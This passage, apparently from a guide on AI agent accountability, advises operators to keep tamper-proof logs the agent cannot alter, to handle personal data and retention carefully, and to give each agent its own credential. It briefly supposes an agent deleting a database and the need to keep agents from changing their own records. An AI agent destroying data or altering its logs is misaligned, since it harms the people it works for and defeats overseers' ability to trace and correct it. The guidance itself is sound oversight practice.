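The operator should keep these records where the agent can't change them, and shouldn't store the credentials themselves in the log. The records can contain customers' personal data, so the operator also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. But it shouldn't delete them too soon. Australian officials took 84 days to read OpenAI's warning. If a stranger takes that long to complain and the shop deletes its logs after 30 days, the shop may be unable to show what its agent did or that it had taken reasonable care.

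Makers have another reason to record what their products do. If the law requires a product to log its operation and it can't, the EU directive lets a court presume that the product was defective. Operators who run several agents should give each one its own credential. If ten agents share a token, the hosting company's log will show that the token was used to delete the database, but not which agent used it or who started that agent.
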